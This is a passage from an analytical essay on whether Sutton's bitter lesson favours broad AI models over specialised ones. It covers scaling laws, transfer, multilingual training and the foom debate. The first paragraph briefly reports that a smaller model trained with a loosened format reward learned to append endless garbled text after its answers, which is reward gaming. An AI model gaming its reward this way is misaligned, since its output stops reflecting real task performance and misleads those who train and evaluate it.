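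The smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to get it to organise its reasoning into clear steps and check its own work, but the larger one started doing both without that reward. The larger model also learned faster. After 3,600 training steps it solved 89% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while the smaller model solved 72% after 5,200.

This is the pattern Sutton describes, since scale removed the need to teach certain habits of reasoning. But the evidence comes from only two models, and Tang and colleagues did not report testing whether the special reward would still help the larger one. They also still had to design a training process that worked. Throughout, they kept a simpler hand-designed reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format and then stopping. When they tried a looser version on the smaller model, that model learned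 to add endless garbled text after its answers. They also designed a four-stage training procedure, including a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, without which training of the smaller model collapsed.

Physics provides evidence in the other direction. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, studied networks that predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces but doesn't change the energy. A designer can build this symmetry into the network or let the network learn it from examples.

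Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that building symmetry into a network makes its error fall faster as training computation grows. They tested this by training four kinds of network at many sizes on up to 34 million molecules. For each kind, the error L fell with the training computation C roughly according to a power law, L = F × C^(−γ), where F and γ are constants that depend on the kind of network. Networks with built-in symmetry had a higher γ. On the usual reading of the bitter lesson, built-in symmetry should only give a head start that matters less and less, which would mean a lower F and the same γ.

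A larger γ means the error falls faster as computation grows. Halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times as much computation, and the last column lists this factor.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | γ | Extra computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Left to learning | 0.14 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Built in, using simple vectors | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.26 | 15 times |
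| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed geometry | 0.40 | 6 times |

With a thousand times more computation, the unconstrained network's error would fall to about 37% of its starting value and eSEN's to about 6%. Networks with built-in symmetry often use graphics chips less efficiently, but the networks' ranking was the same when the researchers measured training time instead of operations.

The researchers tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by adding a training objective based on randomly rotated copies of each molecule, but this did not close the gap. It increased the computation needed for training and left γ about the same. In another experiment, they trained repeatedly on 1% of the data. Rotated copies prevented the network from memorising the data, but eSEN's lead still grew with computation.

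Sutton expects built-in knowledge to reach a ceiling. Perhaps rotational symmetry doesn't because it is exactly true. Deep Blue's value for a half-blocked rook was an estimate that a better player could improve on, but turning a molecule never changes its energy, so there is nothing for more data to correct. This would explain why the symmetry does no harm at scale, but not why it helps more as scale increases. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say the effect seems too large for the obvious explanation, that symmetry leaves the network fewer dimensions to learn. A molecule of n atoms has about 3n coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three.

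I would not extend the result very far, though, because the largest networks had to fit in the memory of a single graphics chip, and the curves could bend at larger sizes.

Training ordinary transformers on this task was unstable, so the study did not test a network like SimpleFold's. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also cite contrary evidence. Brehmer and colleagues found in 2025 that, on a different geometric task, networks without built-in symmetry could match those with it, given rotated examples and enough computation. AlphaFold 3 also succeeded without built-in symmetry.

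Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically". This may explain why the two kinds of evidence differ. A molecule's symmetry can be stated in one line, but nobody can write down exactly how to reason well about a mathematics problem, so a hand-designed reward for good reasoning is a crude guess that can stop helping once a model is large.

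### Where human design remains

In *A Better Lesson*, published within about a week of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the successes Sutton credits to search and learning also took a great deal of human ingenuity. For example, people chose to build convolution into image-recognition networks. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a response to both essays, summarises Brooks's view as the claim that people's choices of design and architecture made these systems work.

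Brooks is right that these systems still depend on human work. People chose Stockfish's threat inputs, SimpleFold's distance penalty and the stages of Ring-Zero's training. The Deep Blue team, however, had to settle thousands of questions such as how much a half-blocked rook was worth, and the machine could evaluate rooks no better than their answers allowed. Stockfish's developers choose the network's inputs and leave the values to training, so an engineer can do that job well without being able to judge a chess position better than the program.

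The methods reading therefore holds well for the values, rules and formulas that these systems use to turn an input into an answer. It holds less well for the choice of inputs, the architecture and the training objective, and least well for training data in fields where experiments are expensive. Sutton could accept some of this, since he wants people to build in methods of discovery. He would find it harder to accept built-in symmetry that becomes more valuable with scale, because that is knowledge about the world.

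Some tasks also still make little use of learning. Nielsen observes that nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator or an operating system, and that human insight has improved the factoring of large numbers more than faster hardware has. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these as not AI problems would define AI as whatever hand-written methods do badly, which would make the lesson true almost by definition. Language models now write a lot of software, but a calculator program they write still adds by explicit rules. When people already know an exact and efficient procedure, a learned system can improve little on it.

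## The argument from the lesson to one broad model

On the models reading, one broad model will take over the work of narrow systems. Sutton's essay gives no argument for this, but one can build an argument from it:

1. Methods that scale with computation outlast methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
2. Confining a system to one task is a way of building in human knowledge.
3. Therefore, systems confined to one task will lose to broad ones.

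Premise 1 is the bitter lesson, and one can accept it while rejecting premise 2. A narrow system "loses" here if a broad model does its task better, or almost as well but so much more cheaply that people stop building the narrow one.

### From general methods to generic models

Few people spell the argument out, but some come close. DeepMind's Gato was a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. The Gato paper, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), cites Sutton for the claim that "generic models that are better at leveraging computation" have tended to overtake more specialised approaches. Sutton had written about general *methods* that leverage computation. Replacing "methods" with "models" turns a claim about how people make systems into what looks like a claim about which systems perform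 best.

A "generic model" could just mean a generic design, and then the sentence summarises Sutton fairly. Later in the paper, Reed and colleagues distinguish between using one network design for many tasks, which is common, and using one set of parameters for all of them, as they did. But the sentence about Sutton appears in a list of reasons for using "a single neural sequence model across all tasks", and Sutton's essay gives no support for sharing parameters.

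Hyung Won Chung's lecture *Stanford CS25*, from his time at OpenAI, also supports premise 2. Chung calls the assumptions that people build into a model "structure". Like Sutton, he thinks structure helps at first and holds a design back as computation grows, but he adds that a design can also have too little of it. Such a design might eventually outperform more structured ones, but only with more computation than anyone has today. Chung therefore advises researchers to add the structure they currently need and remove it later. He thinks they rarely remove it, because it is clever additions that get published.

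Some of Chung's examples of structure restrict a model to one kind of task. BERT, an influential language model from 2018, turned a text into a list of numbers, from which a small extra layer chose a label such as "positive" or "negative". Its designers gave up on having it write text, which made the problem much easier and raised scores on the tests researchers then cared about, but Chung thinks this was not useful in the long term. The original transformer, from 2017, had separate parameters for its input and its output. This suited a program that only translated English into German, but Chung finds it unnatural in a model that should combine what it learns from texts in both languages.

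So a narrow purpose can shape a model's design, and that design can then limit the model when people want it to do more. That doesn't mean the design becomes worse at its original task. Chung reports that when his team trained two models to follow instructions, the one with separate parameters for input and output improved much more. He suspects this was because the training tasks had long inputs and short answers, which suited its design. The design became less attractive when people started to want long answers and conversations, which was a change in the task, not in the amount of computation.

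Another of Chung's examples fits the lesson better. In 2018, letting a model use the words after each position in a text, as well as those before it, raised scores on a question-answering test by perhaps 20 points. It made little difference in the much larger models his team later trained, though he calls this evidence highly anecdotal.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, has applied the lesson to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people to have to organise groups of agents carefully, much as they would build a company. He changed his mind because of how OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. He calls this way of organising agents "the Bitter Lesson applied to the org chart". OpenAI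 set the goals, divided thousands of agents into a few groups, redirected the effort once and had a program pass the best ideas between groups. Within each group the agents organised themselves, and together they sent about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours.

He also recalls the elaborate templates people once wrote to lead a model through a task step by step. Newer models plan the steps better themselves. Broad models have absorbed work in these cases, since the same model can now plan a task, look for information and delegate. But hand-written procedures had done that work before. Nobody had trained a narrow network to manage agents and then seen a language model beat it. Mollick's examples are good evidence that learned organisation can replace designed organisation, which is what the methods reading predicts.

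### Whether focus is a form of knowledge

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the bitter lesson but reject premise 2. They distinguish "the diminishing usefulness of domain knowledge" from the usefulness of specialisation. As computation grows, they expect engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein structures, but they expect the system to keep benefiting from working only on proteins.

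SimpleFold and AlphaZero's chess network show that a general method can produce a narrow model. Both left out much of the knowledge that people had built into earlier systems, but each performed only one task.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialization to remain an advantage because parameters and training are limited, and unrelated tasks use some of them up. Tasks that share parameters can also interfere with each other. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, roughly the result that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. For example, they think a model that has to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either.

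Gato provides a small test of this. Reed and colleagues trained a second network of the same design and size, 1.2 billion parameters, only on 51 Atari games. The second network beat the average human at 44 of them, while Gato did so at 23. Less than a tenth of Gato's training was on those games, and it had to use the same parameters for hundreds of other tasks. Built-in knowledge of Atari cannot explain the difference, because both networks had the same design. The researchers think a larger Gato might do better; they kept it small so it could control a robot in real time.

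AlphaFold, Goldfeder and colleagues' main example, is weaker evidence because the earlier protein programs it beat were also narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues also make an exception for a broad model that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different inputs to different sub-networks, which makes their prediction hard to test. If a broad model matched the specialist models, one could always say that it had specialised internally, even though the specialist models would no longer be needed.

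### How general a finite system can be

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that human intelligence is not general. LeCun had already said this in public, and in December 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*, he accepts that the no-free-lunch theorem means finite systems have to specialise to some extent in practice.

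Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer.

Hassabis and his critics can both be right, because he is talking about what a brain could learn in principle and they are talking about what it can do with limited resources. But the share of possible problems a model can solve is a poor guide to whether specialised models will survive. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern, and nobody wants them solved. A model could fail at almost all of them and still do every job that people now give to narrow software.

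### Whether task boundaries are a human guess

A better defence of premise 2 is that people have to guess where a task's boundaries lie. Someone who trains a system only on protein structures assumes that other data, such as chemistry papers or simulations of other molecules, would not help. That assumption is a human belief about the world, and it could hold the system back just as a wrong rule about rooks could hold back a chess program.

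In one experiment, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training of a smaller Gato, then gave it a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared versions with different earlier training, including one trained only on images and text, without any games or robots.

| New task | Earlier training on everything | Earlier training on images and text only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
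| Simulated robot assembly | Best result, by less | Harmful |
| Gathering apples in a 3D world | Helpful, but no more than training on similar 3D tasks | Helpful |
| Boxing on the Atari | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

Captioned photographs helped a program gather apples, which few people would have guessed. The researchers explain this by saying that the 3D world looks fairly natural. Choosing training data too narrowly can therefore hurt performance. But the images and text made the assembly task harder to learn, and nothing helped with boxing, so including everything is also a guess. Designers of broad models also have to decide how much of each kind of data to use. Reed and colleagues gave extra weight to some datasets by hand.

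The defence also applies only to a system's training data, not to the job it finally does. If a factory only wants blocks stacked, that is a preference, so more data can't prove it wrong. The factory could take a broadly trained model and train it further on stacking. Reed and colleagues did roughly this with Gato, using 500 human demonstrations of a robot putting a blue block on a green one. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a system that started from scratch. But Gato's earlier training had included the same kind of robot putting red blocks on blue ones, so we can't tell how much the images, text and games contributed.

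Premise 2 is therefore true only in a weak form. Limiting the training data to one domain involves a human judgement, but that judgement is sometimes correct, and broad models depend on similar judgements.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

The history in Sutton's essay can't show whether a broad model does better than narrow ones, because the losing systems in his cases were as narrow as the winning ones. More cases of this kind wouldn't help either.

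Such cases can also be used in a less direct argument. If simple learning methods keep replacing complicated machinery in one field after another, perhaps general intelligence is also simple enough to fit in one system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, made a similar argument in 2017. He and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating since 2008 whether a single AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected powerful AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, made by many companies. Yudkowsky thought the overall design, or architecture, would matter much more.

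DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted it as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program used none of the centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result, although on Hanson's view such knowledge should prevent rapid gains across many fields. A single laboratory built it, using a simpler design than its predecessor's, and didn't need components from a large market. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI improving its own design.

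Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn the game. He also admitted that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI. He argued that if even an AI with human-like generality would have to progress slowly, one field at a time, with components from many suppliers, then a program without that generality should not have progressed so easily.

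Hanson answered that they disagreed about how fast one system could improve, relative to everyone else, across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. Computer scientists had already found many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms, for example, order lists far better than any person, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions using little more than matrix arithmetic. Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as another tool of this kind and expected more to follow. In his experience, though, people solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and most of the difficulty lies in managing the complexity. He therefore thought one more simple tool was little evidence either way.

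Hanson thought the best evidence would come from systems that were both strong and broad, because we could look at how complex they were. The human brain was arguably one such system, and artificial ones might follow. He granted that neither view could easily be proved wrong. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a similar view, that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones.

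Hanson had the better argument about breadth. His view already allowed for simple programs that do one thing extremely well, so he had no reason to be surprised by AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero was evidence against the idea that each new field needs its own large stock of human knowledge, and MuZero soon added to that evidence by learning 60 games with one method. Both are evidence that the bitter lesson favours general methods.

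### What language models added

Language models are the kind of evidence Hanson asked for, since they are artificial, broad and strong. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate written after the release of GPT-4, finds some support for each side. GPT-3 was mostly one large transformer, but it could handle many different subjects. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued for, and that Hanson had not expected anything like it. The review agrees that simple networks now do a lot across many fields, but finds no clear prediction of this by Yudkowsky in the record of the debate.

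The review sides with Hanson on the importance of computation. Yudkowsky had estimated that an ordinary desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, but the success of language models depended on enormous amounts of computation. The review also leans slightly towards Hanson on the value of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero had needed no human games, but GPT-4's developers trained it on a large share of everything people have written. They also had to judge how much of each kind of text to include, such as whether 5% or 15% should be computer code. The complexity that Hanson expected in a broad system seems to be there, but mostly in the training data and learned parameters rather than the architecture.

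Hanson's picture of many separate components gave a reason to doubt that one network could be both broad and strong. Language models have removed most of that doubt, which does more than anything in Sutton's essay to support the reading that the lesson favours general models. But language models don't show that a broad network will beat a specialist at the specialist's own task.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, noticed this difference soon after GPT-3 appeared. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he wrote that GPT-2 and GPT-3, much like AlphaGo Zero, showed a simple design with plenty of computation beating more specialised algorithms. He acknowledged that GPT-3 did not beat the best existing system on many individual tasks, but he was willing to bet that it would beat everything else on the whole collection of tasks if no system was trained further for individual ones. A model can have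 the best average over a hundred tasks without being the best at any of them, and someone who needs only one task done may still prefer a specialised system.

### The premises the argument still needs

Cheaper computation makes both broad and narrow models cheaper to train, so it does not by itself favour broad ones. A laboratory with ten times as much computation could use it to train a larger language model or a larger protein model. The argument from the bitter lesson to one broad model therefore requires further premises.

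One condition is *transfer*. Training on other tasks has to improve performance on the task in question by more than interference reduces it. If unrelated tasks only compete for parameters, as Goldfeder and colleagues fear, broad training hurts performance.

Transfer matters most when a specialist can't get enough data of its own, which is common in chemistry but not in chess. As computation gets cheaper, a shortage of data should become a more common reason for specialists to fall behind.

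A broad model could also win because its users share the cost, even with no transfer. If a hundred groups of users pay for one model, it can have a hundred times the budget of a specialist that one group pays for. This also weakens the argument from limited resources, which compares a specialist with a broad model of about the same size. But the cost of running the model matters too, since a user with one simple task may not want to pay for a huge network every time.

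None of these premises follows from the bitter lesson, and each can be true of some tasks but not others. With them, the argument supports the more modest conclusion that broad models will replace narrow ones at tasks where transfer or shared cost gives them enough of an advantage.

### Narrow systems as a substitute

The dispute matters for AI policy because some people hope to get most of the benefits of advanced AI from systems that are not both broad and superhuman. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would still allow many others; the essay's website lists narrow systems, passive "oracles" with wide knowledge, and general systems that are no better than humans.

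For this to work, narrow systems would only have to be good enough for people to accept the rules. They would not have to beat broad superhuman systems, because the rules would keep those from being built. If the models reading is right, people will find the rules harder to accept over time, because growing computation widens the gap between what they are allowed to build and what they could build. If only the methods reading is right, narrow systems will keep improving with computation too, and the temptation to break the rules may stay manageable.

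Yudkowsky doubted that narrow systems could do the most valuable work. In a passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes from the old debate, he accepted that a specialised program like Deep Blue could beat people at chess. But he did not think it would be easy to match people at biological research without "a whole mind and architecture" that could also do other things. He compared a system that could do only biological research to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Research requires forming new hypotheses and planning far ahead, and those abilities are not specific to biology.

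AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can do at least one important part of biology extremely well. Researchers still have to decide which proteins to study, what the structures mean and which experiment to do next. Narrow systems could therefore replace a broad one only if people can divide research into well-defined parts and coordinate them. For science and medicine, Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest possible specialist systems and, where necessary, engineering the coordination between them.

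Mollick's experience is a problem for that plan, because he expected that people would have to engineer the coordination, but the agents did it themselves. A learned coordinator that could run a biology programme would have to understand a lot about biology, money and people. If it did all this better than humans and acted on its own, it would be the kind of system Aguirre wants to prevent. His proposal would leave coordination to people, or to general systems no more capable than people, and coordination could then become the slowest part of the work.

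## When one model trained on many tasks beats many specialised models

How much a broad model gains from transfer and shared cost depends on the task. But however large those gains are, a well-known theorem seems to rule out any model that is best at every task.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The 1990s no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning implies that all learning algorithms do equally well on examples outside their training data when their performance is averaged over every possible problem.

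Suppose a program has studied the records of many patients and must predict whether three new patients are sick or healthy. There are eight possible sets of true answers. Whatever the program predicts, one of the eight agrees with it on all three patients, three agree on two, three agree on one, and one agrees on none. Across the eight sets, the program averages 1.5 correct predictions out of 3, the same as flipping a coin. A program that ignored the records would get the same average and the same spread of results. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives the general result that, for each possible level of error, every algorithm makes that level of error in the same number of situations.

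Scientists often choose between algorithms by cross-validation. They train each algorithm on part of the data, test it on the rest, and keep the one that does best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorem implies keeping the worst one would work just as well, averaged over all possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue for specialisation. They reason that if an algorithm outperforms others only by fitting its problem, a system that concentrates on one problem should fit it better than a general system does. The usual reply is that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, nearly all of which are pure noise.

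*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this reply precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The chance that a random string can be shortened by even 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000. Real data can be shortened easily, and neural networks seem to favour the simple patterns that make this possible. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and trained image-recognition networks on them. Neighbouring "pixels" had no special connection, but the networks still found patterns that held for new data.

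Wolpert warns that anyone who points out that real problems differ from random ones must also show that a particular algorithm suits the problems that actually occur. The experiments with tables are a reasonable attempt to do that, at least for neural networks.

But the theorem is about learning algorithms, so if it counted against anything in this debate, it would count against general methods, not broad models. The reply is also only about methods, because a design that works on many tables may still need a separate network for each. Goldfeder and colleagues are left with their point about limited resources, which doesn't depend on the theorem and which researchers can measure.

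### Transfer and interference

*Transfer*, the improvement on one task that comes from training on others, happens when the tasks share something learnable. For example, a network that has learned grammar from novels needs fewer contracts to learn how contracts are written. *Interference*, the opposite effect, happens when tasks compete for the same parameters, or when an adjustment that reduces error on one task increases it on another. Both can happen at once, and most experiments measure only the net effect.

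A scaling law can show how much is at stake. This is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one alongside their language model Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the amount of data grows.

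Suppose a specialised task has a billion tokens of training text. A narrow model with a billion parameters trains only on that text, while a broad model with 100 billion parameters also trains on a lot of other material. If the other material helps as much as nine billion more tokens of task text would, the formula gives the results in the last row.

| Model | Parameters | Effective tokens | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
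|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 billion | 1 billion | 3.28 | 3.7% |
| Broad, no transfer | 100 billion | 1 billion | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| Broad, with transfer | 100 billion | 10 billion | 2.41 | 8.9% |

The broad model with transfer leads by 0.87, so interference would reverse the result only if it added more than that to the broad model's loss. However, 0.28 of the lead comes from size, and a specialist can also be large if someone funds it. Against a specialist with 100 billion parameters, the lead would be 0.59, all from transfer.

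Transfer matters mainly when data are scarce. If the task instead had a trillion tokens of its own, the same nine billion extra tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.0004, and even slight interference would outweigh that. The broad model would still beat the small specialist because of its size, but a specialist of equal size would match it.

The constants come from general text, so the example shows only the shape of the trade-off. It also applies the formula where it is unreliable, since a real specialist with 100 billion parameters and only a billion training tokens would probably memorise its text and have a loss above 3.00.

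### How much other data is worth

The nine billion tokens were an assumption. Researchers at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure the real quantity, which Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, call the effective data transferred. They trained some networks only on code in the programming language Python, and others first on ordinary text and then on Python. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a network of the same size would need to do equally well without the text. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

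D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of Python in characters and N is again the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was about 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. For a network with a billion parameters and a million characters of Python, the formula implies that earlier training on text is worth about 600 million more characters of Python, or 600 times what the network had. With ten million characters of Python, the earlier training is worth about 900 million more, or only 90 times what the network had.

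Making the network ten times larger multiplies D_T by about 2.4. This matters for the models reading because growing computation can increase the benefit of broad training. With a fixed amount of Python, networks trained only on Python eventually stopped improving as they grew, while networks trained on text first kept improving.

Training on text first can also leave a network worse at Python than training on Python alone. This happened to the smallest networks when Python data was plentiful, and they did not catch up even with far more Python than they should have needed. The earlier training seems to leave the parameters in a state from which they adapt poorly, which Hernandez and colleagues call *ossification*. They did not try hard to fix it, and they suspect that large networks might behave differently.

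A group at Meta studied what happens when one network learns two kinds of data together, such as speech and text. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, proposed this formula for the joint loss:

L_joint = (L_1 + L_2)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first part is the average loss of two separate networks, each as large as the joint one. C is the *synergy*, the most that combining the two kinds of data could reduce the loss. The last two terms are the *competition* between them, which shrinks as the network and the total data D grow. The joint network beats the separate ones when C exceeds the sum of the competition terms. All the constants depend on the kinds of data combined.

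The group used networks with up to 6.7 billion parameters to predict that speech and text would cross this threshold at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a network with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text networks of the same size. Because they made the prediction before seeing the result, this is good evidence that scale can turn competition into synergy, but they tested only this pair at that size. The formula also assumes that competition always fades with scale, so any pair with a positive C must eventually benefit. Seven pairs of data types are too few to establish that as a general rule.

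More recent work shows that the choice of other data matters at least as much as the amount. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open language models whose developers had disclosed their training data mix. Code and mathematics helped each other, and mathematical text was associated with even larger gains on programming tests than code was. Books and encyclopedias were associated with worse results on those tests, and mathematics and books seemed to interfere with each other.

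These were only correlations, so the researchers trained new models to check them. A 150-million-parameter model trained on the mix they predicted would be best for a programming test had 17% less error than one trained on equal shares of everything. The mix they predicted would be worst gave 22% more error than equal shares. The predicted best mix beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, across three tests and two model sizes, though equal shares beat both in one comparison. Hamidieh and colleagues chose a separate mix for each test. A broad model has to use one mix for everything, which is a disadvantage even when most of its data are useful to somebody.

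A broad model can learn tasks that two specialists working separately never could, provided it has training examples that combine their subjects. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained a network on pictures and recordings of digits. In one task, it had to add a digit it saw to a digit it heard and give the last digit of the sum. Neither digit alone gives any clue to the answer. Adding separate pictures and recordings never helped with this task, and the network made no progress until it had about 2,900 examples containing both. A developer therefore can't expect a model to learn to combine two subjects just because its training data include plenty of each.

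### Many languages in one model

Languages are a convenient test of broad training because researchers can add them one at a time and measure the same skill in each. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and data in more than 400 languages.

To measure transfer between two languages, they started with a model that had trained on 42 billion tokens of one language. They then asked how many tokens a second model would need to do equally well in that language if half of its training text were in another. If the other language made no difference, the answer would be 84 billion. A smaller number means transfer, and a larger number means interference. (They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest from other training results.)

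Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But interference was more common. On a scale where zero means no effect, the average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. Help was also often one-sided. Across all pairs, whether one language helped another barely predicted whether the second helped the first.

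Longpre and colleagues put these effects into a scaling law by changing what counts as data. Leaving out a correction for repeated text, their effective data for a language is

D_eff = D_own + τ_1 D_1 + τ_2 D_2 + … + τ_other D_other

where each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the language itself. If τ were 0.1, ten tokens of French would be worth one token of Spanish to a model learning Spanish. For multilingual models this law explained 98% of the variation in loss, against 64% for a Chinchilla-style law.

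They also fitted a formula for what happens as the number of languages, K, grows:

L = L_∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

In this formula, D is the data per language. They found that φ was 0.11, so more languages require a larger model, and that ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less data of its own. Serving four times as many languages equally well takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens.

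If the formula holds from one language upward, we can compare four single-language models with one model that covers all four languages. In the table, a single-language model counts as 1.

| | Four separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 4 | 2.74 |
| Parameters to store | 4 | 1.4 |
| Training computation | 4 | 3.84 |
| Computation per query | 1 | 1.4 |

Sharing a model across languages saves about a third of the data and almost two thirds of the storage, but only 4% of the training computation, and every query takes 40% more computation. The shared model is the better choice for someone short of text or memory, but the worse one for someone who has plenty of text and mainly wants to keep computation per query low. Languages are fairly similar tasks, so sharing might help less when tasks have less in common.

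### Broad training followed by narrow training

Developers can also train a broad model further on one domain, as DeepMind did with Gato. This is called *fine-tuning*, or *continued pretraining* when it uses large amounts of text.

Longpre and colleagues trained models with two billion parameters for single languages, either from scratch or starting from a multilingual model. Starting from the multilingual model gave better results at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers have no clear explanation for this, though it resembles the ossification in the Python experiments, and a different starting model would probably move the crossover. Few specialised tasks have close to 144 billion tokens of text, so for most of them it is better to start from a broadly trained model.

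Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, studied how narrow a model's later training should be. They continued training four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of general language models, on Portuguese web pages. One version of each size trained on a general collection of 58 billion tokens. The others trained only on legal, medical or accounting pages selected from that collection, with 8.4 billion tokens for each field. The researchers repeated these pages so that every version had the same computing budget. They then tested the models on Brazilian professional exams.

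The specialised versions did better than the general one in their own fields at every size, although the researchers had expected specialisation to matter less in larger models, which have room for both general and specialist knowledge. In law, the specialised version's advantage in efficiency grew with model size. With 1.5 billion parameters, the general version needed 1.6 times as much computation as the legal one to reach its best result on the bar exam, and that result was still worse. With 14 billion, it needed 4.3 times as much.

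The specialists did worse than the general versions on Portuguese exams in other subjects, which suggests that they weren't simply trained on better text. The evidence is limited to one collection of web pages and four model sizes. More importantly, every specialist began as a broad model. The study is a good argument for narrowing the last stage of training, but it can't show how a model trained only on legal text would do.

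Ablin, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Soup-of-Experts*, mix breadth and narrowness in another way. Their system, developed at Apple, stores one shared set of parameters S and 128 further sets, E_1 to E_128, called experts. Each set is the size of a small language model with 110 million parameters, so the store holds about 14 billion in all. To make a specialist, the system adds the sets together in chosen proportions:

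specialist = S + α_1 E_1 + α_2 E_2 + … + α_128 E_128

A small network sets the proportions from a description of the domain. During training, the system repeatedly picks a random mix of a few subjects, builds the matching small model, tests it on text from that mix, and adjusts the stored parameters to reduce the error. Afterwards it can build a specialist for a new domain without further training. A few hundred sample texts are enough to set the proportions well, and with three the specialist is about as good as an ordinary small model.

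The researchers tested the system on 16 domains, including patents, medical abstracts and computer code. For the same total training time, its specialists had a lower average loss than either an ordinary small model or specialists trained separately. The comparison favours the shared system because the separate specialists had to divide the training time, whereas someone who needed only one specialist could use all of it for that one. The models were also tiny by current standards. Still, the design shows that people can train a broad system and then run a narrow one.

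### Training costs and running costs

Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and running it takes roughly 2 × N operations for each token it reads or writes. Users can share only the training computation.

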